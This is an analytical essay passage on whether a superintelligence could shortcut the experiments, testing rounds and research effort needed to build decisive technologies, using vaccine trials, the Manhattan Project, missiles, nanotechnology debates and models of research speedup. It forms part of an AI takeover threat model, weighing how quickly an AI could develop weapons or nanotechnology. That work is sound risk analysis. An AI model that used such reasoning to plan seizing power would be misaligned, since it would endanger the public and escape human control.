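Moderna had its first result after 112 days instead of 248. It had planned early looks at the data, the first at 53 cases. On 11 November, Moderna (2020) announced that infections had risen sharply at its trial sites and that the first look would include far more than 53 cases. It included 95, of which 90 were in the placebo group, according to Clinical Trials Arena. By the trial's first full analysis, the placebo group had fallen ill at about 5.7% a year, nearly four times the rate Moderna had assumed.

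A worse epidemic therefore made the trial faster, as Pfizer had anticipated in its plan. Moderna's plan allowed it to choose sites where infection was common, so better predictions of outbreaks could also have sped up the trial by improving the choice of sites. Doubling the infection rate shortens the time needed to count enough cases as much as doubling the number of participants does.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

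In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing vaccines with human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus instead of waiting for natural infections. British scientists tested the exposure step in 2021 on 36 unvaccinated young adults, and 18 of the 34 in the main analysis became infected. At that rate, a placebo group of 100 people would have about 53 infections within a couple of weeks. At the infection rate Moderna had planned for, its placebo group would have needed more than three months to reach that number.

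Critics objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill. Results from young, healthy volunteers were also a poor guide to how well a vaccine would protect the elderly, who needed it most. And researchers first had to grow a suitable virus and find a safe dose, so the British team did not infect its first volunteer until vaccination campaigns were under way.

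A challenge trial would also have needed the dose interval and the safety follow-up. Under the two-month rule, it could not have produced all the data the regulator wanted before about day 88, the same as a conventional trial with 300,000 people. Its main advantage over the larger trial is that it needs far fewer participants to show that a vaccine works, though researchers would still have to monitor thousands of people for rare side effects.

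### Replacing the slow experiment

Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring something that appears sooner than the result they care about. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial collected blood samples partly to find out which immune responses went with protection. Regulators later authorised updated vaccines based largely on antibody levels, without waiting for new volunteers to catch the disease. This saved months, but it was possible only because researchers had already run the slow trials and could compare antibody levels with illness.

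A proxy that seems obvious can also be wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often. A better theory of the heart might have predicted this, but the doctors thought the theory they had was good enough.

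Since its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, the United States has relied on supercomputer simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether its weapons would work. But its scientists can check their programs against more than a thousand earlier explosions, and they mostly simulate designs that the country has already tested. They would have less reason to trust the programs for a weapon based on a new principle.

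### Rounds of test and redesign

As with Amodei's drug that needs three tries in a row, a project can't finish faster than its rounds of testing allow. The number of rounds that must follow one another is its serial depth. If there are $n$ of them, each test takes a time $L$, and people think for a time $h$ between tests, then the total is

$$T = n(L + h) \ge nL.$$

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with a one-week test followed by two weeks of analysis and redesign, for a total of 60 weeks. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would finish in 20 weeks, three times as fast. If it also found a test that took one day, it would finish in 20 days, 21 times as fast as the original project. The one-day test would give a much smaller speedup without the faster thinking, cutting the project only from 60 weeks to about 43.

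A project can also reduce $n$ by doing more tests at once. Suppose a chemist is looking for the right temperature among a million possible settings, and each test shows whether a setting is too high or too low. Testing one setting at a time, the chemist can halve the range in each round and find the answer in 20 rounds. With $m$ tests at once, the number of rounds is about

$$n = \frac{\ln N}{\ln(m+1)},$$

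where $N$ is the number of settings. With 999 tests at once, the chemist needs only two rounds. At a week per round, 20 weeks become two, at a cost of 1,998 tests instead of 20.

This works only if the chemist already knows that temperature is what matters. Los Alamos could not have found its problem with stray neutrons earlier by testing a thousand versions of the plutonium gun, because it had no reactor-made plutonium yet. Such surprises add unplanned rounds of experiments. A superintelligence would presumably foresee more of these surprises than people do, and much of the disagreement about experiments is over how many more.

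### The dispute over nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a hard test for the claim that thinking can replace experiments, because Yudkowsky's best-known scenario relies on it and nobody has built it. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that began in the early 2000s, proposed a machine that would turn simple ingredients such as natural gas into diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place. The machine might be small enough to fit on a desktop.

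The project's history is the main evidence in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. The project's members hoped to finish its first three stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of them worked on theory. In one paper, they simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With a germanium tip, the tool pulled the atoms off again in four out of five attempts. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, reported that the tool worked every time, but titotal doubts that result.

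No experiment has settled the matter. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond proved extremely hard to work with, and apparently only one group had imaged the atoms on the surface in question. Without an image, the team could not have told whether it had put an atom in the right place. The team switched to silicon, where it used the tip of its instrument to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

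titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. AI would speed up the calculations, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed. An AI might get around this with a huge system of laboratory robots, but it would first have to build that system without nanotechnology.

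This is weaker evidence about a superintelligence than it might seem. The detailed part of titotal's forecast covers about a decade and assumes no intelligence explosion. A small, poorly funded project with one laboratory also can't show how long a determined effort would take. The project's most useful lesson is that years of calculations about diamond tools were of little use when experimenters could not see the surface. But a planner who knew the experimental literature well might have spotted that problem and started with silicon.

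*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues more generally that nanomachines lack parts whose behaviour is already known, like the chips that let an experienced engineer design a circuit board that works the first time. An AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would still need research to make them communicate and run software. The post concludes that an AI would need the help of leading laboratories, so people could choose to delay it by years.

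The chance that a design works on the first attempt falls quickly as the number of untested steps grows. If a design has $m$ steps, each with an independent chance $q$ of working as predicted, the chance that all of them work is $q^m$. With 100 steps, that chance is about 37% if $q$ is 99% and about 90% if $q$ is 99.9%.

People who replied to the post think a superintelligence could make $q$ very high. One argues that humans depend on experiments because they make so many mistakes, and that a mind making fewer could go much further between tests. It could also build in safety margins, as engineers did with bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses. These are fair points, but $q$ also depends on what anyone knows about the material. Careful reasoning can't replace a missing measurement unless the result follows from known laws and the calculation is feasible.

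Another reply is that in 2008 people thought even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold 2, which is not a superintelligence, later did so. On this view, a superintelligence would also need to predict only a few proteins, and it could choose predictable ones. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a hard calculation is impossible. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over several decades, and no similar collection exists for diamond machines. The reply is therefore stronger for a first stage made of proteins than for the later stages.

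### What simulation can and can't replace

Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and electrons well enough for almost all of chemistry. But the computing time for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons, because each electron affects all the others. Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, the most common, works from the overall density of electrons instead of tracking each one, and its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. Coupled cluster theory is usually more accurate, but the computing time for its standard version grows as the seventh power. The table uses an assumed time of one minute for ten atoms for both methods.

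| Method | Cost grows as | 100 atoms | 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | $N^3$ | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Standard coupled cluster | $N^7$ | 19 years | 190 million years |

With a million times more computing power, density functional theory could handle 100 times as many atoms, but standard coupled cluster could handle only about seven times as many. Each of these calculations covers a single arrangement of atoms. A simulation of moving atoms typically advances about a femtosecond per step, so simulating one microsecond takes about a billion steps.

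This steep growth comes partly from the methods rather than from nature. Electrons that are far apart barely affect each other, so chemists have developed versions of coupled cluster that ignore most distant pairs. In 2013 they used one on an entire small protein of more than 600 atoms, far more than the standard version could handle. A superintelligence might find many more shortcuts. But an approximation that works for a stable protein may fail while a tool is breaking a bond, when small errors in energy can decide where an atom ends up.

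AI is reducing the computation these calculations require. One of the replies about nanobots mentions FermiNet, a neural network from Google DeepMind that approximates the behaviour of electrons directly. In 2025 Meta and its partners released OMol25, a dataset of more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Models trained on such data can predict the forces on atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, but they inherit its errors. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, is designed to reduce these errors by improving density functional theory itself, using a neural network trained on more accurate calculations for small molecules.

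These methods weaken the claim that accurate simulation will always take too much computation. They don't yet show that an AI could do without experiments, because a diamond surface with a tool pulling on it is very different from most of the molecules in their training data. Chemists could check a few small cases with more accurate calculations, but they would need a laboratory to find out whether real surfaces have defects or contamination that the simulation leaves out.

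Neither titotal nor the people who replied about nanobots estimate how many rounds of testing would be left. If each round took three days, roughly the fastest delivery time in Yudkowsky's protein scenario, 20 rounds would take two months and 200 would take about 20 months. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival could fit about 60 rounds into its lead. But the three days are for delivering proteins, which commercial laboratories already know how to make. The Nottingham team spent ten months on diamond without getting as far as placing an atom.

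## Running stages at once and building before the design is proved

A slow test delays a project only if everyone waits for the result. A project that can afford to waste money can build the factory while the tests are still running, or develop several designs at once in case the first one fails, and crash programmes have done both.

Suppose that proving a design takes a time $D$ and building the plant takes a time $B$. One after the other, they take $D+B$. If the builders start on the first day and the design turns out to be right, the two together take only as long as the slower one, so

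$$\text{time saved} = \min(D, B).$$

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to vaccine factories. Overlapping two stages, known as concurrency, can at best halve the total time. If the plant costs $C$ and the design has a chance $q$ of being right, building early loses $(1-q)C$ on average. Companies normally avoid this gamble. Two vaccine makers said they usually work step by step partly to limit their financial risk, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

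### A plant without its most important part

In October 1942, General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said within a factor of ten, so he could not plan in the normal way. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), the project's leaders decided in November 1942 to skip the pilot stage and go directly from research to full-scale production.

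The Manhattan Project took its biggest gamble on K-25, the plant that enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Workers began building it in June 1943, before anyone had found a suitable barrier, according to OSTI's *Gaseous Diffusion*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The plant was a third complete before anyone solved the problem, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves reduced the risk that summer by leaving out the most troublesome part of the plant and settling for uranium of about 50% enrichment, which Y-12 could then finish enriching, according to Gosling.

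The K-25 plant began production in January 1945. If Groves had waited to start building it until he chose a barrier in January 1944, production would have begun about seven months later, around August 1945, the month the war ended. Building early put at risk a plant that cost $512 million, about a quarter of the whole project's spending. The government lost none of that money because the barrier eventually worked.

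### Backing several routes

The project also tried several ways of making bomb material at once. In May 1942 James Conant, one of its scientific leaders, wrote that five methods looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might make some take six months or a year longer than others. Dropping any of them early might therefore have meant dropping the fastest.

Conant's guess gives a rough idea of the time saved. If the five finishing dates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within a year, a route chosen at random would finish on average six months after the earliest possible date, and the fastest of the five would finish on average two months after it. Running all five would therefore save about four months, or two if the dates could differ by only six months.

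This assumes that every route works, and for a while in 1944 it looked as though none would. The plants were not enriching enough uranium, and the gun design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. But Robert Oppenheimer had kept a small group at Los Alamos working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. He reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. If nobody had studied implosion before July 1944, the plutonium bomb could have come up to a year later.

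Lenfle points out that the project's leaders had treated the uranium enrichment methods as competitors but began to combine them in 1944, so that each plant fed the next. This worked because all the plants made the same product at different strengths. By the end of 1946 K-25 could do the whole job more cheaply, and the government had closed most of Y-12, which had cost nearly as much as K-25. With perfect foresight the government might have built only one of the two, so haste cost the project roughly the price of one large plant.

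### The arithmetic of parallel routes

If six independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, by the formula already used for possible decisive technologies, $1-(1-p)^n$. Trying the routes one at a time would give the same chance but take almost three times as long on average as trying them all at once, and six times as long in the worst case.

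Each extra route adds less than the one before. If each has an independent 30% chance of working, the first adds 30 percentage points to the chance that at least one works, the second 21, the third 15 and the sixth 5. Economists at RAND, an American research institute that advised the Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that pursuing more than three or four routes brought little gain.

Richard Nelson's 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* became the standard treatment of parallel development. His earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), had set out when parallel routes are worthwhile: the advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Nelson wanted planners to start several routes and drop the weaker ones as their estimates improved. If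 there was no hurry, he thought they should do more basic research first.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. It backed six candidates, two on each of three platforms (general methods of making a vaccine): messenger RNA, a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells, and purified protein.

But the six vaccines were not independent, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein. If an immune response to the spike had not protected people, all six would have failed. Vaccines on the same platform also shared any problems with it, such as a side effect or a step that was hard to scale up.

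Ahuja and colleagues built this into a model they used to advise governments. In their August 2020 version, a candidate succeeds only if four things go right. A COVID-19 vaccine has to be possible (90%), the platform has to work (80% for the established ones, 60% for RNA), the particular version of the platform has to work (80%), and the individual product has to work and be mass-produced (50% for a candidate in its final trial). Multiplying these gives a candidate in its final trial about a 29% chance of success on an established platform and 22% on an RNA platform.

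The table applies their figures to several sets of candidates. It counts every candidate as in its final trials, which overstates how far some of Warp Speed's had got, and counts candidates on the same platform as using the same version of it.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance with shared causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three on one established platform, one on another | 74% | 63% |
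| Two on one established platform, one on another, one RNA | 72% | 66% |
| Two on each of two established platforms, two RNA | 84% | 74% |
| Six on one established platform | 87% | 57% |

In a set of four candidates, replacing an established one with a less promising RNA vaccine raises the chance that at least one works, because the RNA vaccine is less likely to fail for the same reason as the others. Adding more candidates cannot raise that chance above 90%, since there is a 10% chance that no vaccine works.

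The programme also overlapped its stages. GAO found that every company that had begun its large final trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first small one. One company said it spent three weeks reviewing its second-stage results before starting the final trial, instead of the usual six months. Companies also ran animal studies alongside human trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they had the results.

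Ahuja and colleagues estimate that building factories early saved three to six months. Adding the five months one company saved on its review gives a total of about eight to eleven months. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, so without overlap a large supply might have taken nearly twice as long. This estimate is rough because the two savings come from different sources, and some of the time saved on the review may have come from working faster rather than overlapping stages.

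The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, but it shared the risk with companies in different ways. Moderna had received development awards totaling $955 million by July, according to GovConWire's *Top Moderna Government Contract Awards*. Pfizer only sold doses to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, so it paid for its own development but had a guaranteed customer if it succeeded.

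American regulators never authorised two of the six vaccines, AstraZeneca's and the one from Sanofi and GSK. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 pharma companies with US contracts to supply or distribute COVID-19 vaccines* values AstraZeneca's contract at more than $1 billion and Sanofi and GSK's at up to $2.1 billion. A third vaccine, from Novavax, had a $1.6 billion contract but was not authorised until July 2022. By this count, about a quarter of the $13 billion went to vaccines that were never authorised, or a little over a third if Novavax's is included as too late. The true loss was probably smaller, because these are the maximum values of the contracts and other countries could use some of the doses.

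Some economists thought the government should have risked more money. Alex Tabarrok and his colleagues had called for the world to spend about $150 billion on some 18 vaccine candidates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*. The pandemic was costing the world about $500 billion a month in lost output, so ending it nine days sooner would have recovered the full cost. A government that feared losing a war might make the same calculation about a weapon.

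### Missiles

In 1954 a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann recommended speeding up Atlas, then the only American intercontinental missile in development. According to a history by the U.S. Space Force, the Air Force gave the job to Bernard Schriever. He prepared factories, bases and crews while engineers were still designing the missile, and popularized the term "concurrency" for this approach.

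Schriever also arranged backups. Some engineers feared that Atlas's thin, inflated body would not survive launch, so the Air Force developed a second missile, Titan, with a different structure. Critics called this duplication, according to Air Force/Space Digest (1964). Atlas and Titan also had separate contractors for each major part, such as the engines and the guidance system, in case one contractor failed, according to Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020).

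The dates suggest that building bases before the missile was proved saved Atlas up to two years, though nobody knows how long the program would have taken otherwise. The Air Force got approval for its first missile base in November 1956, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958, and it entered service in September 1959. If the Air Force had waited for the full-range flight before acquiring a base, it would have started work on the base two years later.

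This approach meant accepting failures and paying for a backup missile. Five Atlases in a row exploded in the months before the missile was due to enter service. The Air Force had developed Titan in case Atlas's body failed, but the body held up, and the first version of Titan stayed in service for only about three years. Its development helped produce Titan II, which stayed in service until the 1980s, so the Air Force did not lose all of that money.

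Schriever also took a smaller risk than it seems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Atlas engines were almost in their final form before work on that version of the missile began.

### When the design changes late

Boeing's B-29, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, combined a pressurised cabin, remotely controlled guns and a new kind of wing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29’s Battle of Kansas*, each major feature might normally have taken five years to test. The Army ordered more than 1,500 of the bombers before the first one flew in September 1942.

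The engine caused the most trouble. It had first run in 1937, but its maker had put it aside to mass-produce older engines, so it had missed years of testing. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype and killed its crew.

The B-29 bomber needed thousands of changes. Workers made some of them on the spot, but four factories were building the aircraft, and it was hard to pass a correction from one to the others. The Army therefore flew new aircraft straight from the factory to modification centres, which were soon overwhelmed. By mid-January 1944 the factory in Wichita, Kansas, had built 97 B-29s, and only 16 could fly. That spring mechanics worked frantically for about five weeks to get the first groups ready for war.

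Each aircraft already built makes a design change more expensive. If a factory makes $r$ aircraft a month and finds a fault after $t$ months, workers have to fix $rt$ of them, so doubling either the production rate or the delay doubles the repairs. The B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project, although late changes account for only part of that. Building before the design was proved probably still saved time. The Army placed its first production order about a year before the first flight, and the rush to fix aircraft in Kansas took up only a little of that year.

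### What a superintelligence could add

Better prediction would reduce these risks. A superintelligence that knew which barrier would work could have started K-25 with the barrier already designed, and one that foresaw the B-29's faults could have fixed them in the design. It might also raise its best route's chance of success from 30% to 90%, making that route alone about as likely to succeed as trying six routes at 30% each. This would matter a great deal to an AI or a small group without the resources to try six.

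But in a project already running six routes at once, dropping five of them mainly saves money. The product arrives sooner only if the abandoned routes were using something scarce, such as the electrical equipment that held up Y-12. Running six routes might also protect a superintelligence from failure less than it would protect people, because copies of the same AI could make the same mistake in all six designs.

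Overlap also reduces the time that faster thinking can save. Suppose a design takes 12 months and building the factory takes 18. In sequence they take 30 months, and an AI that designed instantly would cut this to 18. But people who start both at once, and guess right, already finish in 18 months, so instant design would save them no time. Concurrency and faster thinking remove the same 12 months, so a forecaster can't subtract them twice. The AI could still save the time people lose to wrong guesses, such as the weeks in Kansas.

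Most projects don't save time by overlapping stages. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper by Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who found that experienced managers react with distaste when they learn how the bomb project worked. Someone estimating an AI's speed can therefore fairly allow for overlapping stages when starting from an ordinary vaccine, which often takes about ten years, but not when starting from Moderna's 342 days, because Moderna had already overlapped its stages.

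## How much faster research goes with more researchers

A project can also try to save time by adding researchers, and an AI could do something similar by copying itself. How much time this saves depends on how soon the extra researchers stop being useful. The American mobilization in the Second World War is the best-measured case of a sudden rise in research effort.

### Wartime research in the United States

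In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to work on new weapons. It began with eight members and no staff. A year later it became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD grew to 1,500 people and engaged tens of thousands of scientists (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Its annual spending rose 27-fold in four years, from $6.2 million to $167.5 million. It paid for work on radar, penicillin and malaria drugs, and ran the atomic bomb research until the Army took it over in 1943.

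OSRD hired universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that contractors almost always started work weeks or months before they signed a contract. OSRD therefore cut institutional delay as well as adding researchers. It did little basic science because its leaders thought there was no time for it, so its record is evidence about the shorter kind of lead time, which starts from a known principle.

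Gross and Sampat (2023) give the most detailed measurements in *America, Jump-Started*. They collected all 2,254 OSRD contracts from the archives and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency funded. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

Gross and Sampat then divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster with any OSRD patents, they calculated the share of its 1941 to 1948 patents that the agency had funded, and compared that share with the cluster's patenting in every year from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with high and low shares grew at the same pace before 1940 but diverged afterwards. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970 the most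 heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

The effect was largest in electronics. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. They fell back to the prewar level when it ended, then climbed to more than ten times that level by 1965.

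These results show that a burst of research can change where people invent things, and what they invent, for decades. They are much less useful for estimating how much time the burst saved, because patent counts don't show how many years later radar would have arrived without OSRD. Some of the growth in funded clusters also came from firms that moved their research there from elsewhere. But Gross and Sampat found that American patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50% more after the war than British and French patenting in the same fields, which suggests a real national gain. Within the United States, the gains came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. The funding had no measurable lasting effect on patenting in places with less research to build on.

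A footnote does include one claim about time. In 1946 MIT said its five years of radar work had advanced the field by 25 years, which would be a compression factor of five. But MIT was judging its own laboratory, and nobody can observe how fast radar would have progressed in peacetime.

More effort didn't always produce results in time. OSRD's leaders thought synthesis was the best way to get large amounts of penicillin. They spent heavily on it without success, while the mould-based process overtook it. The malaria programme tested thousands of compounds, but its best drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war.

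The COVID-19 pandemic also brought a rush of researchers to one subject, but with less coordination. By April 2021 they had written more than 130,000 papers on the disease. Gross and Sampat point out that many teams ran trials of the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, and that such trials compete for a limited number of sick patients. During the war, OSRD's medical committee had decided which investigators got patients and scarce penicillin. No comparable body in the United States looked for gaps and duplication across all COVID-19 research, although the vaccine programme coordinated the companies it paid.

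Mobilization may also have made the rest of the economy less efficient. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing (the output from a given combination of labour and equipment) fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. In 1948 it was still about 9% below its 1941 level. According to *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a symposium on Field's work, he attributes the decline to production moving into industries with little experience of making what the military needed, and to the war interrupting the progress of the 1930s.

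The economist Robert Gordon disagrees, arguing that mobilization laid the foundations for postwar growth, which was the conventional view for decades. Field replies that mass-producing ships and aircraft taught manufacturers little of use in peacetime, because the wartime mix of products and relative costs never recurred. This dispute matters less for lead times, because productivity can fall while delivery speeds up.

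### Diminishing returns

The growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use already includes diminishing returns to researchers. In the simplest version, multiplying the researchers by $m$ multiplies the rate of progress by

$$m^k,$$

where $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $k$ were 1, twice as many people would make progress twice as fast. If $k$ were 0, extra people would make no difference. The table shows what a thousandfold increase would do for three values of $k$, the highest of which comes from that model.

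| $k$ | Speedup from 1,000 times as many researchers | Time for ten years of research | Increase in researchers needed to go ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 178 times | 3 weeks | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4 months | 100-fold |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 2½ years | 100,000-fold |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on $k$, and the war doesn't establish its value. If MIT was right that radar advanced five times as fast as normal, and the number of radar researchers had grown tenfold, $k$ would be about 0.7. If the number had grown a hundredfold, $k$ would be about 0.35. Nor should $k$ be estimated from the 30% rise in patents that went with a doubled OSRD share, because that figure relates wartime funding to inventions made decades later, mostly by other people.

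A value that fits a whole economy is probably too high for a single weapon, because a project to build one weapon can't assign extra researchers to new projects.

### When the laboratories stay the same

The formula $m^k$ has no upper limit, because enough researchers could produce any speedup. That is hard to believe if they all have to share the same laboratories. Economists can describe the shortage with a constant-elasticity production function, which with equal weights is

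$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of research, $L$ is research labour and $K$ is equipment, all measured so that today's level is 1. The two halves give labour and equipment equal importance at the start. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are interchangeable. As $\rho$ becomes more negative, the pace gets closer to depending only on whichever is scarcer. At $\rho = 0$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{LK}$, which with fixed equipment is the same as $k = 0.5$.

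If equipment stays at 1 and $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace can then never exceed

$$Y_{\max} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

| Research labour | Pace at $\rho = -0.5$ | Pace at $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace at $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No limit |

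In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the exponent for AI research, where $K$ is computing power. Epoch AI had used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to $\rho$ of about $-0.4$, to illustrate how quickly a shortage of computing power might halt progress. By the formula above, that value limits the speedup to about six times. Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from about $-1.2$ to $-0.15$, but he thinks the value for AI research is most likely between $-0.2$ and 0.

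Some of his reasons are about the estimates. Most of the estimates cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise to use the extra workers. The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, so nobody knows whether the formula holds when labour grows a thousandfold. And they measure the effect of additional workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee.

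Davidson's other reasons are more specific to AI research. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or choose whichever route to better AI needs the least computing power. Based on his judgement of what researchers could do, rather than on measurement, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times implausible and one below thirty somewhat implausible.

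This argument applies only partly to weapons and other physical technologies. Davidson himself says that a washing-machine factory would gain much less than an AI company from optimising every step. A chemist can sometimes run smaller experiments too, but a better theory doesn't automatically give the chemist more reactors. Over the long run, firms also reorganise partly by buying different equipment, which a project with fixed laboratories can't do. If $\rho$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0 for AI research, it is probably lower for most laboratory work.

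Davidson also says that the choice between $-0.2$ and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table the results for the two values already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold.

A commenter on his post objects that the ceiling depends on the starting point. Suppose Bob, a single slow researcher, had all of today's AI computers. He could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about four times as fast as he does, which is absurd, because existing companies already go far faster than Bob would. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if labour and equipment are roughly in balance at the start. If Yudkowsky is right that most laboratories close at night, many may have room for more researchers.

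### Dividing the work and putting it back together

Adding laboratories along with researchers still wouldn't guarantee faster progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one would, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the problem into different tasks, coordinate the people doing them and combine the results.

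The report summarises a paper in which Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds this requirement to the usual models of growth. Those models include the formula $m^k$, in which each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion, however many there already are. He thinks this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

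He therefore introduces what he calls parallelization technology, which covers all the tools and methods that let people or AIs work on a problem at the same time. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once is one example, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. Useful research effort is then

$$E = \min(R, M),$$

where $R$ is the research effort available and $M$ is the most that current parallelization technology can use. Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and a project multiplies its researchers by 1,000, but can find useful work for only 100 times as many as before. Progress becomes 10 times as fast instead of 32 times, and hiring still more people changes nothing until $M$ rises.

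OSRD's programmes show how much $M$ can differ between problems. Chemists looking for a malaria drug could divide thousands of compounds among many laboratories. Radar's parts had to work together, so OSRD kept most of the radar work in one building at MIT, in a laboratory that employed over 4,000 people at its peak. Even so, radar was ready in time for the war, but the malaria drug chloroquine wasn't. How easily people can divide a problem is therefore a poor guide to how soon they will solve it.

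Trammell is mainly interested in whether AI that improves itself would set off an explosion of progress. In the usual models, one can estimate this from how fast AI algorithms have improved compared with the effort spent on them. With his addition, if those models predict an explosion, the outcome also depends on how fast $M$ grows:

- If $M$ grows at least as fast as useful research effort would without the limit, the explosion happens as the usual models predict.
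- If $M$ grows more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it is slower.
- If $M$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

We can't tell from past data which of these is right. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than a shortage of ways to use them, so history contains little evidence about what happens when $M$ becomes the limit. He claims only that hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion.

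He proposes an experiment that could measure how much adding researchers speeds up research. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. At some size, new agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether groups could grow larger before this happened. Problems tend to get harder as people solve the easy parts, and fixing the time helps to separate that effect from the limits of teamwork.

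The result would apply most directly to research that runs on computers. It might show how well agents divide up ideas, but a group designing a weapon would also have to share furnaces and test ranges.

### Faster minds and more minds

Multiplying an AI's speed by its number of copies gives the total amount of thinking, but not when that thinking will be finished. People often use it for both, treating a thousand copies at human speed as the same as one mind running a thousand times faster. If each thought depends on the one before, a mind running 50 times faster finishes the chain in a fiftieth of the time, while 50 copies at human speed take as long as one copy would.

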